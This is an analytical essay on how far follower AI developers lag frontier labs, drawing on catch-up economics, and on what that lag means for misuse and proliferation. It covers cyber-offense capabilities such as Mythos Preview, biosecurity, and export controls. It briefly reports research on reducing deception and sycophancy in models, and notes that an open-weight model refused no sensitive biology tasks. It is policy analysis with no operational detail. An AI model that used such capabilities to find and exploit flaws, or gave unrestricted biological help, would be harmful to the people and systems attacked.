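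Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 did not cover security or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Kimi K3 lagged by about a month and a half on the main Artificial Analysis index, 95 days by Raschka's count, and about five months on ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems, the skills Moonshot had worked on most, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time.

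The difference between public and private benchmarks supports the same conclusion, since lags were almost twice as long on questions that developers couldn't see. The lag on private tests may look longer than it is, for two reasons. People who run these tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer and use another company's copy of the model, which may work slightly worse. OpenAI has also had access to some of the FrontierMath problems. But the lag in ordinary work could be even longer, because leading companies have more paying customers and learn from what those customers do.

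Leaders also have models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Moonshot matched it 8.3 months after that date, when it published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Followers sometimes withhold models too, though usually for days or weeks. Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it worked on safeguards, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 11 days after launch. Safeguards also make closed models harder to test, because a model may refuse a security task that it could do. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models for their tests, but ordinary users can't do this.

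Finally, most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a rough substitute for comparing followers with leaders. OpenAI published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5. The open model scored 140.8 on ECI, a level that OpenAI's o3-mini had passed six months earlier, so this method would put OpenAI six months behind its own closed models. Some followers also keep their weights private. Ho (2026) reports in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, and OpenAI released it only 16 days later. In October, after trailing for much of the year, Google caught up with Fable 5.1, which was then less than eight weeks old. For rich companies that keep their models closed, the lag can be a matter of weeks, though Amazon, which is at least as rich, was six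 months behind with Ergo.

### When the frontier speeds up

A lag in months doesn't measure how much the leader achieved in those months. GPT-5 scored 150 on ECI in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, which is above the earlier trend. That is a gain of about 2.2 points a month since April, although revisions to the index make both rates approximate.

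A follower exactly four months behind would have trailed by 4.4 points at the first rate and about nine at the second. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the slope is 0.21, if the leader scores 72%, a follower 4.4 points behind should score 51% and one nine points behind should score 28%.

The gap in the length of tasks that models can do can also grow while followers' lag in months shrinks. AISI estimates the length of the longest security task that a model can reliably do. Its estimate of how long that length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the newest models have since beaten that trend. If a follower is d months behind and the leader's task length doubles every T months, the leader can do tasks 2^(d/T) times as long. With a lag of eight months, the middle of AISI's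 range for 2025, and a doubling time of eight months, the ratio is 2. With a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of its range for July 2026, and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio is 2.25, although the lag is almost a third shorter.

The gap shrinks only if followers improve faster than the leader. Mozilla's doubling times imply that open models are improving faster than closed models and would overtake them in horizon length in about 11 months if both trends continued. Such extrapolations have a poor record, and K3.1 Pro has already beaten one of them.

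### Bounded and unbounded measures

Followers can catch up with the leader on any measure that has a maximum score, as they did at reading handwritten digits. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue more broadly that "meek" models, those with small training budgets, will approach the performance of the best ones. They expect this even if the leading companies' compute grows exponentially faster, because returns to compute diminish so strongly.

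The argument rests on how pre-training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as compute C increases:

loss = E + a / C^b.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks towards zero as compute grows. DeepMind's 2022 work on training implies that b is roughly 0.15. Suppose a follower has 0.20 of removable loss left and the leader, with ten times the compute, has about 0.14, which puts it 0.06 ahead. After both increase their compute 100-fold, the follower has 0.10 left and the leader 0.07, so the gap has halved. Even a leader with unlimited compute would then be only 0.10 ahead, because the gap can't exceed the follower's removable loss. If the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, the gap may widen for a while before it narrows.

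This convergence need not occur on measures without a ceiling. If a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a follower that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps, and a leader that gets 99% right has an even chance of completing 69. If both cut their errors to a tenth, they get 99.8% and 99.9% of steps right. The difference between them on a one-step test shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the follower now has an even chance of completing about 346 steps and the leader 693, so the difference in task length grows tenfold. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, which changes these figures, but a small difference in reliability can still make a large difference to how much work a model can do alone.

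The July forecasts in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* show the trend lines for Chinese and American models crossing in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which cannot go above 100, but never crossing on ECI, which has no upper limit. The ceiling may not be the main reason for this difference. When the essay's author stretched the top of the Artificial Analysis scale to correct for it, Moonshot and Z.AI still showed faster bursts of progress than the American companies. Training for the tests and distillation could also explain those bursts.

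Using loss to predict who will catch up has another problem. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same pre-training loss, so two developers could reach similar losses while one moved further ahead in capability through reinforcement learning. The meek-models argument is therefore strongest for a fixed task with a clear limit on performance, and much weaker for open-ended work such as research, where a leader can always move on to a longer or harder problem.

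## Whether catching up and leading need different organizations

A follower that catches up with the leader has nobody left to copy. To move ahead, it has to do original work with an organization that developed while copying others. Economists have studied the same problem in countries because several grew very fast by adopting foreign technology, then slowed down before becoming as rich as the leaders.

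### Growth by imitation and growth by innovation

In 1952 the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backward countries have an advantage because they can adopt technology that others have already paid to develop. He also thought they needed unusual institutions to use this advantage, such as powerful banks or an active state that could steer money into large factories.

Aghion and Howitt (2005), in *Appropriate Growth Policy*, put the idea into one equation. Call a country's average productivity A and that of the world frontier Ā, so that a = A/Ā measures how close the country is to the frontier. Each year the country improves on its own technology in a fraction μₙ of its industries, which multiplies their productivity by γ, and adopts the frontier technology in a fraction μₘ. Its growth rate is

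growth = μₙ(γ − 1) + μₘ(1/a − 1).

The term with μₙ is growth from innovation, which is the same however far behind the country is. The term with μₘ is growth from imitation, which is large when a is small and disappears when a reaches one. If the frontier grows at a rate g, the country eventually settles at a fixed fraction of it:

a* = μₘ / (g + μₘ − μₙ(γ − 1)).

Suppose the frontier grows by 2% a year, a country brings 5% of its industries up to the frontier each year through imitation, and innovation adds 1% a year. The country could double its rate of imitation or its rate of innovation.

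| | Growth at 25% of the frontier | Growth at 90% of the frontier | Where the country settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 16% | 1.6% | 83% of the frontier |
| Imitation doubled | 31% | 2.1% | 91% |
| Innovation doubled | 17% | 2.6% | 100% |

When a country is far behind the frontier, doubling imitation nearly doubles its growth, while doubling innovation hardly changes it. Innovation is worth more close to the frontier, and in this example only more innovation lets the country reach the frontier.

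A country that only imitates, at the same 5% rate, settles at 71% of the frontier, the level the frontier reached 17 years earlier. If the frontier speeds up to 4% a year, the country eventually falls to 56% of the frontier but is only 15 years behind. We would therefore expect a fairly steady lag even from a follower that only copies. Epoch AI finds that the lag of open-weight AI models has been roughly constant, but we can't tell from this alone whether their developers are innovating.

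*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) adds to the equation an account of what kind of organization is good at each activity. Firms in its model both adopt and innovate, and choosing able managers and firms matters more for innovation. A mediocre manager can usually run a factory built to a known design, but may well choose the wrong new design. Countries far from the frontier therefore do well with an "investment-based" strategy, which keeps existing firms and managers in place and gets them to invest as much as possible. Countries nearer the frontier do better with an "innovation-based" strategy, which involves younger firms, shorter working relationships, less investment and stricter selection.

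In the working paper of the same title, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) show that a country may give up the investment-based strategy too soon, in which case subsidies or limits on competition can help it for a while. It may also never give the strategy up, and so never reach the frontier, because the firms that profit from the strategy bribe politicians to keep it going.

König, Lorenz and Zilibotti apply similar reasoning to individual firms. In their model, a firm near the frontier has few better firms to imitate, so it does its own research, while a firm further back tries to copy. Differences in productivity persist even if all firms start out identical. A company can therefore be a follower for a long time without being badly run.

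Aghion and Howitt's main example is Europe after the Second World War. European labour productivity grew by 3.5% a year in the 1970s, compared with 1.4% in the United States, but between 1995 and 2000 the European economy grew more slowly than the American one. They blame policies and institutions that suited imitation, which Europe kept for too long. This is plausible, but the slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because by their own equation growth from imitation shrinks as a country approaches the frontier. Europe would therefore have slowed down with any institutions. Only the fall below the American rate needs another explanation, and they attribute that partly to information technology, which Europe was badly placed to exploit.

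The theory has held up well enough that Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) build a new version of it in *Technology and Economic Development*. They put more weight on absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and adapt useful technology from elsewhere. As their model predicts, countries with better education and management tend to use more advanced technology, though they stress that these are correlations. They also consider a threshold below which a country is too far behind to absorb much at all. So copying also takes skill, some of which may overlap with the skill needed for original research.

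### Weapons that became harder to copy

The advantage of backwardness depends on copying being easy. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that copying the best weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become so complex. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China should have had the easier task, since it had foreign investment, access to world trade and a large espionage effort.

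Mauro Gilli explained to Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, why stolen designs help less than people expect. The designs may be out of date and often leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. A tiny error, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a slight variation in the width of a cooling hole, can cause failure. Even a perfect part may corrode because of the metal next to it. China had worked on jet engines for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

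Andrea Gilli told Gady that most objections had come from political scientists, while engineers and managers in the defence industry largely agreed with the argument. Mauro Gilli said the most common objection was that a determined state will find a way. The engineers' opinion deserves some weight. But the two researchers had made the same case about drones, which they thought were harder to build and use than people assumed, and in 2019 Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. From 2022, Russia and Ukraine used cheap drones against each other in enormous numbers. China has also fitted its own engines to its stealth fighter since then. Complexity seems to delay copying most when every test is slow and expensive and the product has to work first time. It matters much less for cheap products that engineers can improve by breaking many of them.

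*Imitation, innovation, disruption* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) notes that many people expect AI to offer a cheaper route to countries without an old defence industry, but argues that imitation, innovation and disruption in armaments have all become more demanding, especially for ships and aircraft. AI models don't fit this pattern well, because the best followers have recently been months behind, whereas China was decades behind on jet engines. A follower whose small training run fails loses hours and can try again the same day. AI chips are more like jet engines, so a country could be good at copying models but bad at copying the hardware that trains them. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that Chinese companies will narrow the gap in compute much within two or three years, partly because China would have trouble scaling up its own chip production.

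### How much of the work a follower can skip

Followers in AI hope to save mainly on exploration. A leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower that learns which one succeeded can in principle go straight to the final training run. This would save a great deal, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to basic research, synthetic data generation, experiments on how methods scale, and similar work.

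This estimate depends on what counts as a final run. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version of a model, so the other nine-tenths includes rehearsals for that run and any models that OpenAI trained but decided not to release. Not all of the other nine-tenths was therefore a search for new ideas, and a follower would have to repeat some of it.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute for research and development and spends ten of them on final runs, while a follower has ten units in all. If the follower could copy perfectly, it could spend all ten on final runs and match the leader's. If it needed half of them for experiments, its final runs would be half the size of the leader's. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did, they would be a tenth of the size. The effect of a tenfold gap in compute therefore depends largely on how many experiments the follower can avoid.

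MiniMax and Z.AI provide a test because both disclosed their spending on research compute in January 2026, when they were preparing to go public. Epoch AI used these disclosures to work out that they spend more on experiments than on final runs. In the example above, that would mean final runs less than half the size of the leader's.

Companies that are catching up may run so many experiments because they know only the outline of the leaders' methods and need to experiment to reproduce them, or because they are trying to do something original. The spending figures don't show which, and often the staff probably couldn't tell either, since an engineer trying to get a half-described method to work will usually try some variations that the leader never considered. Either way, a company that is catching up already needs a research department.

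Epoch AI used a tenfold compute gap as its standard case because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. It considered whether companies that far behind might innovate faster than the leaders. Lack of compute pushes them to look for efficient methods and take risks, whereas a leader may stick to a proven recipe because a failed run would cost it much more. This pressure produced DeepSeek's compressed working memory and its training algorithm for reasoning. But the Transformer, the laws of how models improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Perhaps a poorer company could have made these discoveries too, since it isn't clear that they needed much compute.

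Economists have found that knowledge spills over between companies. In one study Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for research progress, but an effect of this size would hardly make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI concludes that followers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

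According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this pays for serving customers. Epoch AI puts training at about $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. But a company with many customers can also use its revenue to pay for more experiments, while a follower that gives its models away has to find that money elsewhere.

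### Companies with money

Compute isn't all that matters, or the richest technology companies would lead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their AI labs got perhaps half of that, because Google rents out computers and Meta uses many of its own to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Even so, Meta's lab was among the five with the most compute in the world.

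Meta nevertheless fell behind. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed users, and the largest of them, Behemoth, did not clearly beat its rivals despite a very large training run. That summer Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI to run it, and offered researchers at rival companies enormous sums to join. In the growth model's terms, Meta had plenty of investment and was switching late to selection. By early April 2026, it had still not released its next generation of models.

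A year may be too short to judge a new laboratory that had to build a team and train a model in that time. But money may also be a poor way to buy originality. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson cite research showing that inventors who went to work for large established firms earned more but produced less innovative work afterwards. This may not apply directly to AI researchers, who may need the compute that only large firms have.

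Amazon was still about six months behind with Ergo in December 2026. It is among the world's largest sellers of computing, but it wasn't among the five developers with the most compute in late 2025. It has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. Like the French Defence Ministry in the early 1960s, Amazon may have had other priorities, so its lag is weak evidence of how hard it would be for a company of its size to catch up if its survival depended on it.

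xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, went the other way. It built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 specialised chips in about four months, and in February 2025 its model Grok 3 was the first to reach a score of 45 on the Artificial Analysis index. A company less than two years old had reached the frontier, largely by buying and building faster than anyone else. This is the investment-based strategy in a nearly pure form.

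Grok 3's lead lasted a week, until Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less training compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, were both probably inefficient for their size. Their developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. There may be good commercial reasons for this, but SpaceX has found that some of its chips are worth more to its rivals than to its own researchers. The growth model would predict roughly this for a company that was better at investment than at innovation.

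Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet it took the lead in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Good researchers evidently made up for part of the difference. But Anthropic never had to change from a follower into a leader, because it was founded by people who had built the leading models at OpenAI. Its success shows that a company can lead with less compute than its main rival, and is much weaker evidence about whether a company that has always copied could do the same.

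The leading AI companies don't all share one structure. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti argue in *Vertical Integration and Distance to Frontier* that firms far from the frontier do best to keep production in-house, while firms close to it gain from outsourcing some of it, so that managers have time for innovation. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it owned hardly any AI compute in 2024 and rented what it needed, while xAI built its own. Google doesn't fit, because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres, yet has been at or near the frontier for years.

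### What AI agents can reproduce and discover

AI agents now do some of this research themselves, which allows a more direct comparison of reproduction and discovery. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tested reproduction by asking agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without looking at the original code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 small requirements that a grader could check separately. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%.

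On three of the papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead in the early hours because it wrote code quickly, but then it mostly stopped improving. These scores are out of date, since the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than the models tested. Still, they show that much work was left even with a complete paper to follow, and developers trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic usually have much less than that to go on.

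*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two tasks. It uses the public contest in which Muon became known, where successive records had cut the time needed to train a copy of GPT-2 from 45 minutes to under three. The researchers gave agents the program behind one record and asked them to make it as fast as the next record's program. Some agents got no hints about the improvement, while others got hints ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) to a description written like a research paper.

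Without hints, the agents recovered less than a fifth of the speed-up that people had achieved. With the most useful hints, the best agent recovered a little under half. Knowing the idea therefore more than doubled what an agent could do on the same problem, with the same computer and starting program. But even with the idea written out, a lot of practical work remained, as it did for the builders of the fission bomb. The results without hints may also overstate the agents' ability to discover ideas, since some of the records were public before the models were trained.

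By August 2026 agents could do much more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had agents work on ten faults in small open-weight models, each with a way to measure it. The faults included deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, so nobody had a better method for them to copy.

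The same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether models can judge research that nobody has done yet. A model sees two proposals for safety research and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate of 77% for a human expert. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

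With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every answer would usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results can't show that the newer models are worse. But they make it unlikely that any of the models is as good as the experts. The experts may be wrong too. Even 77% is far from full agreement, and nobody will know which proposals were better until someone has carried them out.

These experiments suggest that agents do best when a computer can score their work, whether or not somebody has done it before. The agents that reduced the ten faults and those in the speedrun both had scores to improve. The amateur who got a proof of Erdős's conjecture from a single prompt had picked a problem with a definite answer. The proposals in TASTE have no automatic score.

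A follower nearly always has a score to aim at, because it can run the leader's model and its own on the same tests. A leader often has one too, since even the best model does badly on many benchmarks. But a leader also has to decide which of many untested ideas deserves a large training run, and nobody has a reliable way to test that in advance. Agents therefore probably take over a larger share of a follower's work than of a leader's.

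Followers don't necessarily gain more overall, because the leaders have better agents, sometimes months before they release them, and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter a great deal within a few years and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents keep getting cheaper to run, writing the code for an experiment will cost very little, and the compute for the experiment itself will matter more. Companies with a lot of compute, or with someone who is good at choosing experiments, will benefit most.

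### How sharp the difference is

For companies near the frontier, the organizations needed for catching up and for leading seem to differ only in degree. Google trailed for much of 2026 and drew level in October, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview 16 days after its announcement. Neither company could have reorganized in that time. Companies near the frontier have the same researchers, the same computers and much the same habits whether they are ahead or behind, and they are usually ahead in some capabilities while behind in others.

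The way a company decides what to work on changes as it approaches the frontier. A follower knows that a capability is achievable, and if its model scores worse than the leader's, it knows it has more to do. When a leader's experiment fails, the leader doesn't know whether the idea was bad or just badly executed. It needs people whose judgement is good enough to act on without proof, and managers who will fund work that may come to nothing. China's nuclear ministry took that risk on the hydrogen bomb by patiently supporting a theory group of only about 40 people.

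The difference is sharper for companies that rely mainly on distillation. A company that trains its models on the outputs of a leader's models can get close to the leader with a small staff and few experiments, but it learns little about how to develop models without the leader. If the leader stopped selling access to its best models, the company would have to build its own system of tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning and hire people who know how to run it. However, Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers could aim for models that are cheap for their level of capability, and a company with that aim may never need to lead.

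Outsiders can't easily tell whether a follower is mainly distilling or is close to being able to lead, because both kinds of follower can have the same scores and the same lag. How a follower spends its research compute and whether other companies adopt its methods are better evidence. DeepSeek was already doing the kind of research a leader does when it published its training algorithm, a year before R1 made the company famous.

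## Which of the two matters for proliferation and misuse

A model used to commit a crime only has to be good enough for the job, even if its developer never leads the field. If a harmful use needs a fixed level of capability, the number of people with access to models at that level matters more than how far the frontier has moved past it. The danger first exists when leaders advance the frontier to that level, and everyone else has until followers catch up to prepare for it.

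### The threshold argument

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how close the world is to human-level AI has a frontier target, and can concentrate on the few developers with the largest training runs. Stopping a novice from engineering smallpox in a garage is a fixed-capability target, so the government has to worry about everyone who can reach that capability, a group that grows each year as the cost falls. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year.

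Some simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose that anyone who can use a dangerous capability without supervision has a chance q of attempting serious harm with it in a given year. If N people have the capability and act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose q, the chance that any one person makes an attempt, is one in 10,000. The chance of at least one attempt is then 0.1% with ten people, about 10% with 1,000, and 63% with 10,000. With 100,000 people, an attempt is almost certain. These figures would stay the same even if the leader's next model were twice as capable, provided that the leader keeps control of it.

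The value of q is invented, and N is harder to count than it looks because it should include only people whose use nobody can monitor or stop. This excludes the paying customers of a closed model.

The argument also covers only one danger at a time. A faster frontier passes more thresholds in the same period, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. If preparing for each new danger takes two years, defenders work on one at a time when a new danger appears every two years, but on four at a time when one appears every six months. Toner concedes that her approach could fail if several new threats arrived together within a few years. So the speed at which the frontier advances still matters for misuse, even if how advanced it is at any moment doesn't.

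The preparation period starts when defenders learn that a capability is coming and ends when attackers can get it. Toner calls this an adaptation buffer, and Heim and Pilz call it a critical period. Governments can lengthen it by delaying attackers or warning defenders earlier. Toner's example of an early warning is the uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon.

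### From Mythos Preview to open weights

The best-documented case is the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but held back general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of flaws, while its last public model had found about 500 in open-source software. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, meaning that trusted defenders get the stronger model first.

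Followers needed several months to catch up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) confirmed that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published on 16 June, was still at the level of February. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the joint British and American tests, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, gave selected security partners access first, and published the weights about two weeks later.

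If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, as Anthropic says, the preparation period lasted from 7 April until about 28 August, a little under five months. But by Barry's broader measure, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, the period lasted almost seven months, until at least 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic could have added about six weeks by giving its warning when its own staff began using Mythos Preview.

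It is harder to say how much defenders got done in that time. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but developers still have to fix each one and users have to install the fix. Epoch AI's researchers showed in October that an open-weight model could exploit some flaws after developers had published a fix but before users had received it. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers for a while if it reaches users slowly.

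The case also shows that the threshold is not sharp. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a capable model that criminals can run privately could help them with many tasks at once. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos Preview, but anyone could download it and use it unobserved. A Lawfare article made a similar point about Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January that was useful for several security tasks even though it was worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. So some of the harm may come from models well below the level that prompted Anthropic's warning.

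Ho reports that sceptics questioned the warning, arguing that GPT-5.5 had about the same security skills and that its launch had not brought the trouble Anthropic seemed to expect. This is fair evidence that a model with these skills can be on the market without immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, because OpenAI could monitor how customers used GPT-5.5, while Z.AI can't monitor people who run its weights on their own machines.

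Publishing a model also doesn't let everyone run it at once. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion class. At one byte per parameter, they need about 320 gigabytes and three terabytes of memory respectively, far more than a home computer has. States and organized criminals can buy or rent machines with enough memory. A lone amateur may have to wait until a smaller model reaches the same level, which would give defenders extra time against the most numerous but least skilled attackers.

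### When defenders have the stronger model

The threshold argument leaves out the defender's capability, which matters in computer security because attackers can't use a flaw that has already been fixed. Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. These developers could also run many more copies of their models than attackers could. If defenders' models always stayed six months ahead of attackers' models, the situation might be fairly safe however capable both became.

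A stronger model helps defenders only to the extent that people act on what it finds. Suppose an open-weight model could find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with a better model have already found all of them. Repairing 90% in time would leave 100 flaws, and repairing 99% would still leave ten, when an attacker may need only one. An even better model wouldn't change these figures unless it also sped up the repairs. Toner accepts that frontier models can defend against older ones to some extent, but treats this as one part of preparing.

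Many defenders also don't have the best model. Project Glasswing served a small number of organizations, and most people who maintain a small hospital's network or little-known open-source software were not included. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that when Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.AI has a commercial interest in saying so, but Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

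The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, but large software companies can move much faster, and they can protect many hospitals at once by fixing the products hospitals use.

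### When attack is easier than defence

Defence may be harder in biology than in software. Heim and Pilz think biology may favour attackers so much that even a much better model would not be enough to defend against an attacker with a weaker one. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. A better model might shorten development a lot and the other steps much less.

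A six-month delay may be enough to repair the most important software, but it is not enough to build vaccine factories unless governments start long before anyone demonstrates the dangerous capability. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures are also slow. She says that she is no expert and that the list is only a sketch. Most of the measures would be just as useful against a natural pandemic, so governments don't need to be sure about AI before paying for them.

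Some of this period has already passed. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took that as the moment when preparation should begin. By the spring of 2026, open-weight models had passed OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, on Epoch AI's general index. SaferAI later found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models on biological tasks and refused none of the sensitive ones it was given. A general index measures skill in biology poorly, and good answers are not enough to make a weapon, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge. Still, anyone relying on a long delay in biology should assume that much of it has passed.

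Heim and Pilz add in a footnote that some specialised biological models might be dangerous without needing much training compute. For these models, there may be no well-funded developer that reaches a dangerous capability first and gives everyone else a warning.

If defence is much harder than attack, the threshold argument leads to a different policy. A preparation period has little value if no available defence would work, so it matters more to stop anyone from reaching the capability, or to keep it within a very small group. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to watch for such capabilities early and to have ways of delaying their spread, including tighter control of computing power.

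### Adaptation and restriction

Toner's main opponents are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose a nonproliferation strategy to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious groups. They would track the location of advanced chips, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and require technical safeguards against misuse. Toner accepts most of their premises. She agrees that AI may soon make very harmful attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions. She also agrees that there are few alternatives to nonproliferation if the aim is to contain a capability indefinitely.

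She rejects that aim because the necessary controls would grow every year. A government would at first have to watch a few companies with enormous computing centres, later universities and medium-sized businesses, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. She thinks such a system would take away a great deal of freedom and then fail. She would instead accept that the capability will spread and use the time before it does. In computer security, that would mean training the operators of essential services, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a major attack.

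*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for more effort of this kind, but as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do. Toner's position is closer to this than her title suggests. She favours keeping new frontier models private for a while and delaying open versions. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that many want only a delay of a year or two. They also tend to be at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control, and she says her argument doesn't apply to that problem.

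The remaining disagreement is mostly about how bad one attack would be and how long a delay is achievable. Even burdensome controls may be justified for a few extra months if one attack with a released model could cause a pandemic, but probably not if the likely result is more ransomware. The short preparation periods of 2026 somewhat weaken both sides' positions. They make indefinite nonproliferation look unrealistic, but five to seven months is also very little time for the large public projects Toner has in mind. A year's delay would help her plan much more now than if followers were still years behind.

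### Chips and stolen weights

Export controls on AI chips make more sense for limiting who can work at the frontier than for keeping others from reaching a fixed level of capability. Toner thinks they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could realistically limit how many organizations can build the huge computing centres that train frontier models. In an interview with Wiblin, she said there had been very little agreement on what the American controls on China were for. This matters partly because a policy can succeed at one of these goals and fail at the other.

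The controls can still lengthen the preparation period by a few months. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, halving a follower's compute delays the follower by log 2 / log r years. This is about four and a half months at 6× a year and just under three months at 20× a year. Such a short delay hardly prevents proliferation, but it adds a lot to a preparation period of five months. The delay would be shorter if the follower evaded the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling a stronger model.

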